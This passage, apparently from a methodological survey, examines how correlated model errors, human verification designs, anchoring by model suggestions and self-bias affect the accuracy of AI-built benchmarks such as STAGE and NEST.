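In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority choice of 100 people counted as the correct answer. The correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single model at 71.8%. In a simulation, the majority vote of nine judges with the same individual error rates but independent errors was right about 94% of the time.

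Even when the models all gave the same answer, as they did for 319 items, 9.1% of the answers were wrong. If they had erred independently, about 0.02% would have been wrong. Asking them to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested newer models on choosing the better of two answers. The table gives the results for 400 pairs.

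| Judges | Average accuracy | Correlation of errors | Effective number | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models, each with two prompts | 63% | 0.18 | 3.8 | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six leading models and five small open ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three leading models in the second row came from different developers, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Adding weaker models made the panel more independent, but its majority vote was no more accurate than that of the three leading models. On a second, harder dataset, the mixed panel's majority vote was the most accurate. The effective number therefore describes how strong agreement is as evidence, but a builder can't use it to predict which panel will be most accurate.

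It is also unclear how much it helps to choose models from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models shared substantially more errors when they came from the same developer, and also when they were individually accurate. In Kohli's study, the developer made little difference, and each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different developers.

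When several models get a question wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority of them was right on 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

People share errors too, especially when a text is misleading or the guidelines are vague, but apparently less than models do. Kohli estimates that ten people are equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent annotators on the same kind of items. The estimate is rough because the calculation drew labels from a pool and did not follow individual annotators.

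Disagreements between people can also be a better warning of mistakes than differences between a model's repeated runs. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), an expert relabelled 120 TikTok items for hostility to immigrants without seeing the earlier labels. The expert agreed with 96.3% of unanimous crowd labels but only 71.8% of split ones, so most of the doubtful labels were on items that had divided the crowd. The expert agreed with the model Qwen on 75.8% of the items. In 26 of the 29 disagreements, Qwen had found hostility and the expert had not. Running Qwen several times would probably not have revealed this tendency.

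Voting among models can still help. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) found that it generally improved agreement with human majority labels for harmful election posts, particularly when the models came from different families. Nakamura and colleagues found that majority voting raised agreement between models and people, whether the vote combined the models' labels or the people's. These results are compatible with Kohli's, because a panel can beat its average member without beating its best one. A builder with enough gold labels to identify the best model should test that model alone against the panel. Without such labels, a vote is a reasonable way to avoid relying on a bad model, but agreement among the models does not prove that a label is correct.

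### Keeping the disagreement

Voting and adjudication both produce a single label, which can hide that a text has two defensible readings. Ke, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?*, therefore kept five independent human labels for each of 10,500 items in seven datasets. They first ran a pilot and clarified the guidelines, so unclear rules should explain less of the remaining disagreement. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, still ranged from 0.39 for judging whether a text reveals private medical information to 0.84 for sorting billing questions. The annotation cost $4,078, or about eight cents a label.

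Keeping every annotator's label lets researchers check whether a model is uncertain about the same items as people, and lets later users settle disagreements by a different rule. If a builder publishes only the majority label, users can't tell a three-to-two decision from a unanimous one.

The main objection to preserving disagreement is practical, since a benchmark has to mark each answer right or wrong. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) acknowledges that researchers question the idea of one true label, but argues that they still need a gold standard to test a model against. Its own annotators labelled evaluative language, and the researchers struggled to judge the labels because they did not know whether the annotators had included implied opinions. That kind of disagreement mostly reflects a gap in the guidelines, so it is better to fix the guidelines and label the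 items again than to preserve it.

Ke and colleagues offer a compromise that counts an answer as correct if it matches at least two of the five human labels. This accepts a second reading when more than one person supports it. But when people split three to two on a yes-or-no question, both answers count as correct, so the item can't distinguish a good system from a bad one. It would be better to leave such items out of the score and report how many there were.

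For clusters, the builder should keep each annotator's complete grouping, because majority votes on separate pairs can contradict one another. A convention such as how to label "Vice President Biden" needs only one rule and one key. If careful readers still disagree about the Smith on the quay, the builder can make two keys, one for each reading, and score a system against the closer one. This works for a few ambiguous mentions, but ten independent ones with two readings each would need 1,024 keys. In a long novel, scoring the ambiguous mentions separately is more practical.

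## What does human verification catch, and what does it miss?

Voting and adjudication leave some errors in the labels, so many dataset builders have people check the result and then describe it as "human-verified". The term can mean very different amounts of work. The logic dataset MALLS contains English sentences that GPT-4 translated into formulas, and its builders declared 1,000 of these translations human-checked. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) reports that 42 of the first 100 were wrong. Three had syntax errors, which a program could have found. The other 39 were syntactically correct but did not mean the same as the English sentence.

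What a check can catch depends on which items people look at and what they see before they decide. There are four common designs:

| Design | What the person sees | Which items | Errors most likely to remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent labelling | The source text and the guidelines | Usually a sample | The person's own slips, and everything outside the sample |
| Correction of suggestions | The text and the model's label | All | Plausible mistakes by the model |
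| Selective review | The text and the model's label | Those that a model flags | Mistakes that the model did not flag |
| Sequential review | The text and another person's label | Usually all | Mistakes that the first person made or accepted |

Independent labelling gives the clearest evidence about a model, because the model's labels can't influence the person. But it saves no time, so builders mostly use it on samples. The other three designs take less time, and most of what builders call verification uses one or more of them.

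### How much time checking saves

Checking a label is usually quicker than making one, especially if the checker doesn't have to search for the evidence. *STAGE* reports a pilot with five screenplays in which each item came with links to the scenes that supported it. The links cut the average checking time from 5.4 minutes to 1.8, and kappa between the annotators rose from 0.62 to 0.80. Without links, an expert may have to search about 30,000 words to find out when a character changed her mind. If the links saved as much time on each of the benchmark's 5,010 questions about events across scenes, they saved about 300 hours in total.

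The links may not explain all of the improvement. In the same pilot, the screenplay supported 94.2% of the answers to questions made with this linked material, compared with 62.5% for questions made from the raw text. Sound questions are quicker to approve. Two experts who follow the same links also read the same scenes, which raises their agreement even when the deciding evidence is in a scene that nobody linked.

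Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) saved time on a much larger set in *LLMs for automatic annotation of Mandarin narrative transcripts*. Each of 207 speakers, aged 3 to 88, had told two stories from pictures, and annotators had to mark which of 17 story elements, such as a dog's wish to catch a mouse, each telling contained. Labelling by hand took about ten minutes per story, or 69 hours for all 414. The model DeepSeek-R1 labelled them in three hours, and people then checked each one in about three minutes. The total was 24 hours, 65% less than labelling by hand, and the people's time fell by about 70%.

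Zhao and colleagues did not measure how accurate the checked labels were. Their agreement figures come from 64 stories that two people and the model labelled separately. The model's average kappa with the people was 0.79, and the people's kappa with each other was 0.87. The model agreed with the people almost perfectly on references to time (0.97) but much less on places (0.56) and a character's attempts to do something (0.63).

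Some of DeepSeek-R1's mistakes were easy for a human checker to accept. When a child said that the dog pestered a boy because it wanted to eat his sausages, both human annotators marked the dog's goal. DeepSeek-R1 marked the goal and also the moment when the dog notices the sausages. The child's sentence implies that the dog has noticed them, so a checker with three minutes per story might well leave the extra label in.

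### How suggestions change people's labels

Anchoring matters most in such cases. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured it in a preregistered experiment, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data. They hired 410 people online, who made more than 7,000 annotations. The main material was 200 quotations from conversations in New York about Covid vaccines and community support, with 20 possible labels. Five people annotated each quotation, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

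One group saw only the quotations. Other groups also saw labels suggested by GPT-4, shown as a list, as a list described as coming from AI, or as answers already highlighted on the form.

| Result | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested labels that at least three of five people chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| Suggested labels that all five people chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's average F1 against the human labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |
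| GPT-4's F1 on "Health Education & Support" | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Quotations labelled "Basing decisions on data" | 4 | 19 |
| Average seconds per annotation | 54 | 66–79 |

The last column gives a range where the figures cover all three displays. The single figures are for the plain list.

GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns, so its F1 rose only because people's labels had moved closer to them. The largest rise for any label was 0.56. Llama 3.1 70B gained about as much as GPT-4 when people saw its suggestions, going from 0.44 to 0.79. Labels that people assign after seeing a model's suggestions can't be used to score that model fairly, and they can also change a study's findings. "Basing decisions on data" went from the least common of three personal motives for vaccination to tied for second most common.

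The suggestions did not make people faster, although the groups that saw them also had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. People who saw suggestions were generally more confident in their work. They failed about as many simple test questions as the others, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the result. Saying that the suggestions came from AI made little difference to how helpful people found them.

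It is less clear that the labels got worse. People working alone agreed only poorly or moderately on this task, and a suggestion can draw an annotator's attention to a theme they overlooked. The experiment had no expert labels to show how much of the change was improvement. But the suggestions did make agreement less informative, because people who follow the same suggestion agree with one another whether or not it is correct.

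Model suggestions can anchor experts too. In an earlier and much smaller study, *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) asked four policy experts to assign 20 topics to the paragraphs of interviews about AI policy in India. Each expert labelled one interview alone and another with GPT-4's labels visible. Agreement between expert and model was higher with suggestions for all four interviews, with an average kappa of 0.715 compared with 0.439 without them.

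These experts did work faster, going from 96 to 225 words a minute. The faster rate is close to ordinary reading speed, which leaves little time to consider 20 topics for every paragraph.

Before this, the experts had drawn up the list of topics. Two of them started from 22 topics proposed by GPT-4, mostly grouped or removed them, and ended with 12. The other two started from scratch and ended with 27. All four then agreed on a final list of 20, including five topics that GPT-4 had not proposed in any form. One of these was policing and surveillance, which the experts strongly argued for including. Without the two experts who had not seen GPT-4's list, the final list might have lacked all five.

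Some evidence also suggests that trained annotators can resist bad suggestions. *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting* (Belcavello, Matos and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2009 study by Rehbein, Ruppenhofer and Sporleder. Some annotators started from scratch, some corrected a program's output, and some corrected good labels to which the researchers had added errors. Starting from existing labels improved overall quality, and annotators made the same kinds of mistakes in all three conditions. The researchers had gold labels for comparison, so they could distinguish improvement from anchoring. However, the suggestions came from a much older program, and a modern model's mistakes are probably harder to recognise.

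### What people add to a machine's annotation

Belcavello and colleagues ran a similar comparison with a newer program. The annotation used FrameNet, which describes typical situations and the roles in them. A purchase, for example, has a buyer, a seller and goods. An annotator marks each word that calls up such a situation, then the words that fill its roles.

Five annotators worked on 311 sentences from Brazilian television news. They annotated some sentences from scratch. In a second phase, they corrected annotations that LOME, a program built on a language model, had produced for others. Across the 12 news stories, they accepted 140 of LOME's annotations unchanged, edited 1,570 and deleted 513. They also added 210 new ones, about 11% of the final total.

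These people were clearly not approving everything they saw. Starting from LOME's output also led to fuller annotation, with an average of 160 annotated words or expressions per story instead of 129, partly because people working from scratch left more sentences without any annotation. It saved little time, as each sentence took 13 minutes instead of 15.

There was a small sign, however, that people correcting LOME's output missed some of the roles it had left out. FrameNet requires annotators to record certain roles even when the sentence only implies them, as "the car was sold" implies a seller. LOME can't record implied roles, and its output contained only 34% of the required roles. People correcting that output recorded 90.7%, compared with an average of 95.8% for people working without it.

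The evidence for this is weak, since the figure fell in five stories, rose in four and stayed the same in three, but it fits what happened with the experts' topic lists. People who start from a machine's work can easily change or remove what is there, but they need to look beyond it to notice what is missing.

### Reviewing only what a model flags

When a dataset is too large for people to check in full, a model can choose what they check. *MELON* (Hur, Song and colleagues, 2026) used this method for a collection of long videos. A language model had written three to five event summaries for each video, with start and end times. Gemini 2.5 Flash then compared the summaries with the 3,600 test videos and flagged 617 as possibly wrong.

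Three experts reviewed the flagged videos. In 493 cases, at least two of them voted to change or remove something, so about 80% of Gemini's flags were correct. Hur and colleagues also checked a random sample of 100 of the 2,983 videos Gemini had passed and found errors in three.

A 3% error rate among the passed videos would mean about 89 faulty ones. The sample had only 100 videos, so the true rate could plausibly be between 0.6% and 8.5%.

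| Quantity | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty videos that Gemini passed | 89 | 18–254 |
| Share of all faulty videos that Gemini flagged | 85% | 66–96% |
| Share of the test set still faulty after review | 2.5% | 0.5–7% |

The last row assumes that the experts repaired every fault in the videos they reviewed. About 16% of the test videos were faulty before the review, so the experts removed most of the errors by reviewing a sixth of the videos.

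Gemini probably finds most errors, as Hur and colleagues conclude from the 97 clean videos, but that figure alone doesn't show it. If only 3% of all the videos had been faulty and Gemini had flagged videos at random, about 97% of the unflagged ones would still have been clean. The conclusion also depends on the 493 faults among the flagged videos, and even with both figures, Gemini may have missed up to a third of the faulty videos.

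Brunello and colleagues tested selective review on MALLS and on FOLIO, a similar dataset in which they had found errors in 42.5% of the items. They had Gemma 4 judge each formula as correct, incorrect or uncertain. It judged about half of the items correct, and it was right about more than 97% of those. A reviewer who started with the uncertain items and then read the ones judged incorrect would reach 90% correct labels after reading 20% of FOLIO or 5% of MALLS. A reviewer reading in random order would have to read 76% of either dataset.

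Those savings come from a simulation with a perfect reviewer. Real reviewers are less reliable. Brunello and colleagues' two reviewers at first disagreed about whether the original formula was correct for 7% of the MALLS items and 9% of the FOLIO items. Most of the improvement also came from Gemma, which had rewritten the formulas it did not accept. Only 58% of the MALLS formulas were right at the start, so a reviewer who corrected 5% of them could not have brought the total to 90%. Most of the labels in a dataset built this way would still be silver, because nobody would have read them.

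Selective review misses mistakes that the flagging model shares with the labelling model. Reviewers should therefore always read some unflagged items too, preferably mixed with flagged ones so that they don't know which are which.

### When the second reviewer sees the first one's work

Many builders have a second person check the first person's corrections. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) did this for *CineMME*, a benchmark of 975 short film clips. Programs proposed 23,603 stretches of speech, each with a transcript, start and end times, and the speaker's face. One person corrected these proposals, and a second person, who could see the first one's decisions, then reviewed them. The work took about 1,600 hours, including the questions about the clips and a final check.

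| Decision | Same decision at both stages | Kappa | Marked "no" in the final log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the transcript right? | 95.0% | 0.90 | 44% |
| Are the times right? | 94.6% | 0.89 | 48% |
| Is the speaker right? | 97.7% | 0.94 | 24% |

The last column excludes segments with no recorded decision. People withheld approval from nearly half of the transcripts and times, which shows how much the builders needed human checks. The second stage also mattered, since reviewers disagreed with the first annotators in about 1,190 cases on the times alone.

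The kappas would be excellent for two people working independently, but they can't be interpreted that way here because the second person reviews the first person's labels. Suppose the first person makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 labels, and the reviewer changes only wrong labels.

| Mistakes the reviewer finds | Agreement between the two | Mistakes left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100 |
| 50 | 95% | 50 |
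| All 100 | 90% | 0 |

A reviewer who approves every label without checking it produces perfect agreement and corrects no errors. Agreement of 95% could therefore mean that the first annotator made few mistakes or that the reviewer missed many. Liu and colleagues are careful to present their figures only as consistency between the two stages. To measure how reliable the labels are, someone needs to relabel a sample without seeing the earlier decisions.

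The order of work also affects which mistakes each person catches. The first person sees the program's proposed label and may be anchored by it. The reviewer then sees a label that the program proposed and a person approved, which looks more trustworthy than a label from only one of them. A plausible mistake that gets past the first person is therefore likely to get past the reviewer too.

### Why reviewers overlook missed merges

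Merge-or-split decisions add a further problem, because the evidence of an error may be far from the label. Suppose a model has made two records from the story about Anna and the Smiths, one for Anna, who locks the surgery, and one for "the doctor", who sits down in her coat. A reviewer who checks either record against the text will find that everything in it is correct. Both records describe the same person, so there should be only one, but the reviewer can see this only by comparing them.

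A false merge is usually easier to find than a false split. If the kitchen Smith and the telephone Smith share a record, the reviewer sees on one page that the same man puts the kettle on and then rings the house from the harbour office. The advantage is smaller for main characters, because two wrong mentions among several hundred are easy to overlook.

Checking every pair of entities for false splits takes far too long. At ten seconds a pair, an average English screenplay from *STAGE* would take about 166 hours. Source links don't help much either. A link from Anna's record leads to the surgery, where the text supports the record, rather than to the later page where somebody calls her "the doctor".

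A human checker can more easily confirm that something is absent from a short text than from a long one. When DeepSeek-R1 labeled an element as absent from a Mandarin story, the checker could reread the whole story in a minute or two. A checker would have to know an entire novel to confirm that no other record in it refers to Anna.

Scene boundaries have the same asymmetry. Reviewers who see only the boundaries a model has placed can reject false ones, but they won't find missing ones. They may not reject all the false ones either. Panela and colleagues' readers, as a group, did not reject boundaries placed near the middle of an event.

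Builders can bring the distant evidence together before the review starts. A program can show reviewers pairs of records that share several facts and ask whether both describe the same person. For scenes, reviewers can read the text with the boundaries hidden, mark their own, and compare the two sets. They can also list the characters from memory after reading the story, then check whether any of them has two records. These checks take longer than approving records one by one, so builders may want to reserve them for the characters and scenes that the benchmark's questions depend on.

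Corrections should also be easy to undo, since reviewers can wrongly merge two records too. *STAGE* stores each correction as a separate entry with the action, the reason and the scenes that support it, and keeps the model's original version. If someone later finds that the Smith on the quay was the harbour official after all, they can reverse that merge without repeating the rest of the review.

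## What happens when a model is scored on data it helped to build?

Human review rarely removes every mistake in a model's labels. The remaining mistakes affect every system's score, but they do the most harm when the model that made them is later scored on the same data, because it will tend to repeat them and be marked correct. This circularity raises the model's score, and the size of the increase is called self-bias.

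A model can influence its own score in five ways:

| What the model did | With the Smiths | Why its score can rise |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote the questions | Asks only about the Smith it finds easy to identify | The test leaves out what it finds hard |
| Labelled the items | Puts the kitchen Smith and the telephone Smith in one cluster | Its answers match its own mistakes |
| Filtered the items | Discards a question because its own answer differs from the key | The questions it would get wrong disappear |
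| Made suggestions to people | Shows an annotator that the two Smiths are one man | The human labels move towards its own |
| Judges the answers | Accepts the reply that one man did both things | It may favour answers like its own |

Human labels are therefore not always a safeguard, as the anchoring experiment by Schroeder and colleagues showed.

### How the worse model can come first

Suppose model A answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time and model B 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. If A's answers become the labels, A scores 100%. B matches a label when both models are right (0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%) or both are wrong (0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5%), so it scores 86%.

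| Answer key | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 90% | 95% |
| A's labels | 100% | 86% |
| A's labels after people fix half of the errors | 95% | 90.5% |
| Labels from an unrelated annotator who is right 95% of the time | 86% | 90.5% |
| Correct labels, without the questions A gets wrong | 100% | 95% |

If people fix half of the errors, the worse model still scores higher than B. They would have to fix about 74% for B to match its score.

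The third and fourth keys both have 95% of their labels correct, but A leads on one and B on the other. A builder who reports only the share of correct labels therefore hasn't shown that the ranking is fair, because the ranking also depends on whose errors remain in the key.

The last row shows that filtering can reverse a ranking even if every label is correct. Filtering can also lower the score of the model used to filter. If a builder makes a test difficult by keeping only the questions that A gets wrong, A will score 0% and B will score 95%.

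### How large is self-bias?

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, had seven language models each write and label a test, then gave every test to all seven. Some tests were harder than others, so they divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of reference models on the same test. They then compared this relative score with the model's relative score on a test made by people:

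self-bias = relative score on the model's own test − relative score on the human-made test

For example, a model might get 66% on its own test and 60% on the human-made one. If the reference models average 60% on both, its relative scores are 1.10 and 1.00, and its self-bias is 0.10.

Average self-bias was 0.103 in maths and 0.058 in language understanding. Some of the models had probably seen the human-made questions during training, which distorts the figures for individual models but can't have changed these two averages. The seven models were also the reference group, so their relative scores on any test average exactly 1. An average self-bias of 0.103 therefore means that the models scored about 10% above the group's average on their own maths tests.

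The researchers then tried to separate three causes by letting the model make only one part of the test:

| Cause | How they isolated it | Maths | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Human questions with the model's labels | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Choice of questions | The model's questions, with another model rewording and labelling them | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Writing style | Human questions and labels, with the model rewording the questions | 0.021 | 0.006 |

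Wrong labels make up 67% of the total in maths and 80% in language understanding. These shares are approximate, because the three causes add up to more than the self-bias measured on the complete tests. The researchers also used OpenAI's o3-mini in place of human annotators to isolate the effect of the choice of questions, so any mistakes it shared with the models would affect that figure. But wrong labels are probably still the main cause, because their share is much larger than those of the other two.

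Yuan and colleagues also prove that the models in a group will, on average, match their own labels at least as often as those of a randomly chosen member of the group. The two rates are equal only if all the models are equally likely to give any particular answer. An individual model that answers inconsistently can still match another model's labels more often than its own. Suppose one model always answers yes to a question and another answers yes 60% of the time and no otherwise. The first always matches its own label. The second matches its own label 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, but matches the first model's label 60% of the time.

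### Mixing tests from several models

The *SILENCER* method reduces self-bias in two stages. Within each test, the models pool their lists of topics, reword one another's questions, and reconsider their labels after seeing the other models' answers. The builder then combines the tests, giving more weight to those whose results agree with the combined test.

| Self-bias | Maths | Language understanding | Commonsense reasoning |
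|---|---|---|---|
| No changes | 0.121 | 0.080 | 0.110 |
| Reconsidered labels only | 0.111 | 0.058 | 0.102 |
| All three changes within each test | 0.100 | 0.052 | 0.093 |
| The same, with the tests combined equally | 0.022 | 0.008 | 0.018 |
| The same, with the tests weighted | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

Reconsidering the labels helped only a little, although wrong labels were the main cause. It raised the share of correct labels from 87.7% to 89.2%, as judged by o3-mini. Most of the improvement came from combining the tests, which also brought the model rankings closer to those from the human-made tests. In maths, the correlation with scores on the human-made tests rose from 0.79 to 0.94.

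Combining tests from several models reduces self-bias partly because each model is scored on fewer of its own questions. If seven models contribute equally, each wrote only a seventh of the test. An equal mixture from three models had a self-bias of 0.031, compared with 0.008 for a mixture from seven. But the contributors as a group may keep a small advantage over a new model, which has written none of the questions. Mixing also can't remove a mistake that all the contributors make.

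### Models that judge as well as write

A program can check a maths answer against a key, but a translation has many acceptable versions, so benchmark builders often ask a model to grade it. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when one model both writes the test and grades the answers.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts in each of four languages: Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo. All three models translated each text into English, and the model that had written the text graded the translations from 1 to 6. The researchers then ranked the translations of each text by grade. The table gives the average ranks, where lower is better.

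| Translator | Gemini's test | GPT's test | Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

Each model came first on its own test. Claude won its own by the widest margin, so anyone choosing a translator by that test would have picked Claude, which came last on the other two tests.

Xu and colleagues define self-bias as a model's rank on its own test minus its average rank on the other models' tests, so a negative number means that the model ranks better on its own test. They also measured the effects of writing and judging separately, using an unrelated scoring program to grade the translations when a model only wrote the texts, and human-written texts when it only judged.

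| Role | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the texts | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Judged the translations | −0.30 | −0.44 | −0.30 |
| Did both | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 |

All three models favoured themselves significantly more when they both wrote the texts and judged than when they only wrote the texts, and the researchers conclude that the two biases compound. This is good evidence that judging adds to the bias from writing. It is less clear that writing adds to the bias from judging, because Gemini and GPT favoured themselves slightly more when they only judged than when they did both. The texts were different in the judging-only condition, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

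The study had no human grades for these translations. If a model was better than the other two models' evaluations showed, some of its apparent self-bias would be justified. But this can't explain why each of the three came first on its own tests.

Self-bias was much smaller when the models wrote in English and translated into Bemba or Aymara. This is probably because a model that is weak in a language falls back on a few patterns, which it then handles better than other models do. More than a fifth of Gemini's texts in Aymara and Bemba repeated the same words over and over, and Gemini was somewhat better than the others at leaving the repetition out of its translations. GPT was an exception on open-ended chatbot questions, with a self-bias of −0.21 in English and −0.22 in Bemba.

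Choosing varied texts reduced self-bias somewhat in a comparison of each model's 50 most varied texts with its 50 most repetitive ones. When the models only wrote the texts, Gemini's self-bias shrank from −0.24 to −0.17 and Claude's from −0.21 to about zero. When the models also judged, Claude's shrank only from −0.69 to −0.60, and GPT's hardly changed.

The three models did rank the weaker systems in the same order, with Gemma 3 27B first, Mistral Large second and Qwen3 32B third. A model-made test may therefore be good enough to separate systems of clearly different quality, even if it can't fairly compare the model that made it with one of similar quality.

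### Does the bias extend to related models?

A builder could leave the model that made the test out of the ranking. This works well if the other models' errors are independent of that model's errors. On A's labels, a model with accuracy b would score 0.1 + 0.8b, so the remaining models would still rank correctly, but the gaps between them would shrink and a perfect model would score only 90%.

Excluding A from the ranking works much less well if one of the remaining models is related to A. Suppose model C is also right 90% of the time, and half of its errors are the same as A's. C scores 90% on A's labels because the two models are both right on 85% of items and make the same error on another 5%. B is more accurate but scores 86%, so C ranks above it even though C had no part in making the test.

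Such overlap is plausible, although *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* and Kohli disagree about how much a shared developer matters. A model trained on the answers of another company's model can also resemble that model.

Neither of the two self-bias studies examines whether a model benefits when a related model built the test. Yuan and colleagues included GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and several models connected with Qwen, and every model took all the others' tests. They didn't compare related pairs with unrelated ones, which would be a simple way to answer the question. Until somebody does this for the models in a benchmark, it is safer to assume that close relatives of the model that built it may benefit.

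### When the shared habit is lumping

Merge-or-split labels may be especially vulnerable, because mistakes in them are often systematic. Suppose a model merges any two characters with the same surname, and a novel has one Smith with six mentions and another with four. The model's answer key puts all ten mentions in one cluster, and a system that makes the same mistake scores 100%. A system that correctly separates the two characters finds only 21 of the key's 45 pairs of mentions. Its pairwise F1 is 64%, and the builder will conclude that it splits characters too often.

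The questions would have the same flaw. A model that has one record for both Smiths has no basis for writing a question about which of them telephoned. The benchmark would therefore lack the questions that could reveal the model's habit of combining different people, and checking the existing questions one by one would not add the missing ones.

A model that labels scene boundaries may start a new scene at every arrival. This isn't necessarily wrong, so people reviewing its labels may leave the boundaries as they are. A system that also prefers short scenes will then outscore an equally defensible system that prefers longer ones. Correcting wrong labels can't remove this advantage, because the boundaries that create it may not be wrong.

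These are predictions, because neither of the self-bias studies by Yuan, Xu and their colleagues measured self-bias in coreference or scene boundaries. They used maths, general knowledge, commonsense questions, translation and chatbot prompts. Self-bias could be larger in coreference and scene boundaries because of shared habits, or smaller because the evidence is in the text, so models don't have to rely on memory.

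Researchers could test whether a model's labels favor models with similar habits by using texts that already have gold labels, such as the three novels used to test BookCoref. Several models would label the novels, and a program would score each model against the gold labels and against every other model's labels. If models that tend to merge characters scored much higher on one another's labels than on the gold ones, that would be direct evidence of this bias.

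### STAGE: one model as builder and judge

The screenplay benchmark *STAGE* is a useful real example because it depends on identifying characters and what happens in each scene. DeepSeek-V4-Pro extracted the characters and events, generated the questions and reference answers, and later judged the tested systems' answers. The ranking contains eight other models (three versions of Qwen3, two of Llama 3.1, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6), so no ranked model wrote or graded its own test.

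The judge is independent of the models it evaluates, as the paper says, but it isn't independent of the answer key, which it largely produced.

To test the judge, two people graded 1,000 outputs without knowing which model had written them or how DeepSeek had graded them. They agreed on 91.7%, and a third person settled the rest. DeepSeek matched the final human verdict on 90.3% of the outputs, with agreement of 93.0% on answers to questions about events across scenes and 85.8% on role-playing responses. These figures somewhat understate the gap between DeepSeek and the human raters. If the third person always sided with one of the first two, those two matched the final verdict on an average of about 96% of the outputs.

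This is still good evidence that DeepSeek grades much as people do. But it does little to show that the answer key is correct, because the human raters followed the same scoring rules as the judge, and for questions those rules compare each answer with the key. If the key wrongly treats two characters as one, careful raters and the judge may well give the same wrong grade.

Other checks covered the references. People reviewed all 5,010 questions about events across scenes, corrected 210 and replaced 120. For the character-tracking task, they checked a sample of 1,200 claims and verified 94.5%. But the reviewers had instructions to settle ambiguous names by looking them up in the benchmark's list of entities, which DeepSeek had produced and people had reviewed. If a false merge survived that review of the list, a reviewer who followed the instructions would probably approve every question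 based on it. False merges were the more common error in the researchers' test on difficult records.

The likely effect on the ranking depends on the gaps between models. With the best retrieval method, GPT-5.5 averaged 62.5% on questions about events across scenes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 61.6%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 61.2% and the largest Qwen3 60.8%. A slight resemblance to DeepSeek could change the order of these four, but it could hardly explain why Llama 3.1 8B scored 38.1%.

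### NEST: a model that helps to measure agreement

Models had even more roles in *NEST* (Asgarov, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,005 full-length films with about 103 labelled events each. Grok-4.1 Fast led the labelling, working mainly from transcripts of audio descriptions, the narration professionals write for blind viewers. Grok and three versions of GPT-5 then checked the events against the descriptions, plot summaries and scripts.

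For comparison, five people labelled five films, with two people working separately on each. They didn't see the automatic labels, so those labels could not have anchored them.

| Agreement | Weighted kappa | Similarity of meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Between two people | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Between people and the automatic labels | 0.50 | 0.51 |

Asgarov and colleagues conclude that the automatic labels reach 86–88% of the consistency between people, but the similarity scores came from GPT-5-mini, which had also helped to check the automatic labels. It may give higher scores to events worded in a way it has already approved. The method of pairing events could also raise the automatic labels' scores. GPT-5-mini compared each human event with the closest automatic one, and the average film has about 103 automatic events but only about 70 human ones, so each human event had more chances of a close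 match. Having a few people rate a sample of the same pairs could show whether either effect matters.

GPT-5-mini also judged some of the answers, and GPT-5 was one of the systems tested. The table compares GPT-5 with the best of the other models not trained on the benchmark.

| Task | Who scored it | GPT-5 | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the event in a scene | GPT-5-mini | 12.5% | 8.0% |
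| Say who did what to whom | GPT-5-mini | 25.0% | 10.6% |
| Find the scene where an event occurs | A program | 2.5% | 5.9% |
| Classify the relation between two events (F1) | A program | 40.8% | 34.2% |

GPT-5's largest lead was on a task judged by a smaller version of GPT-5. This is very weak evidence that the judge favored GPT-5, because it was tested on only ten films, the other models were tested on different sets of films, and GPT-5 also led on a task that needed no judge. Asgarov and colleagues note that the judge belongs to the same model family and warn against comparing GPT-5's results directly with those of the other models.

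The researchers also had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge about 200 answers, and it agreed with GPT-5-mini on 88%. Much of that agreement could be due to chance, because most answers in the benchmark are wrong. If each judge accepted 8% of the answers at random, they would agree on 0.08² + 0.92² ≈ 85%. The researchers used a stratified sample, which may have contained a larger share of correct answers, and that would make 88% stronger evidence of reliability. To detect a bias in GPT-5-mini toward its own model family, they would need to compare the two judges on GPT-5's answers.

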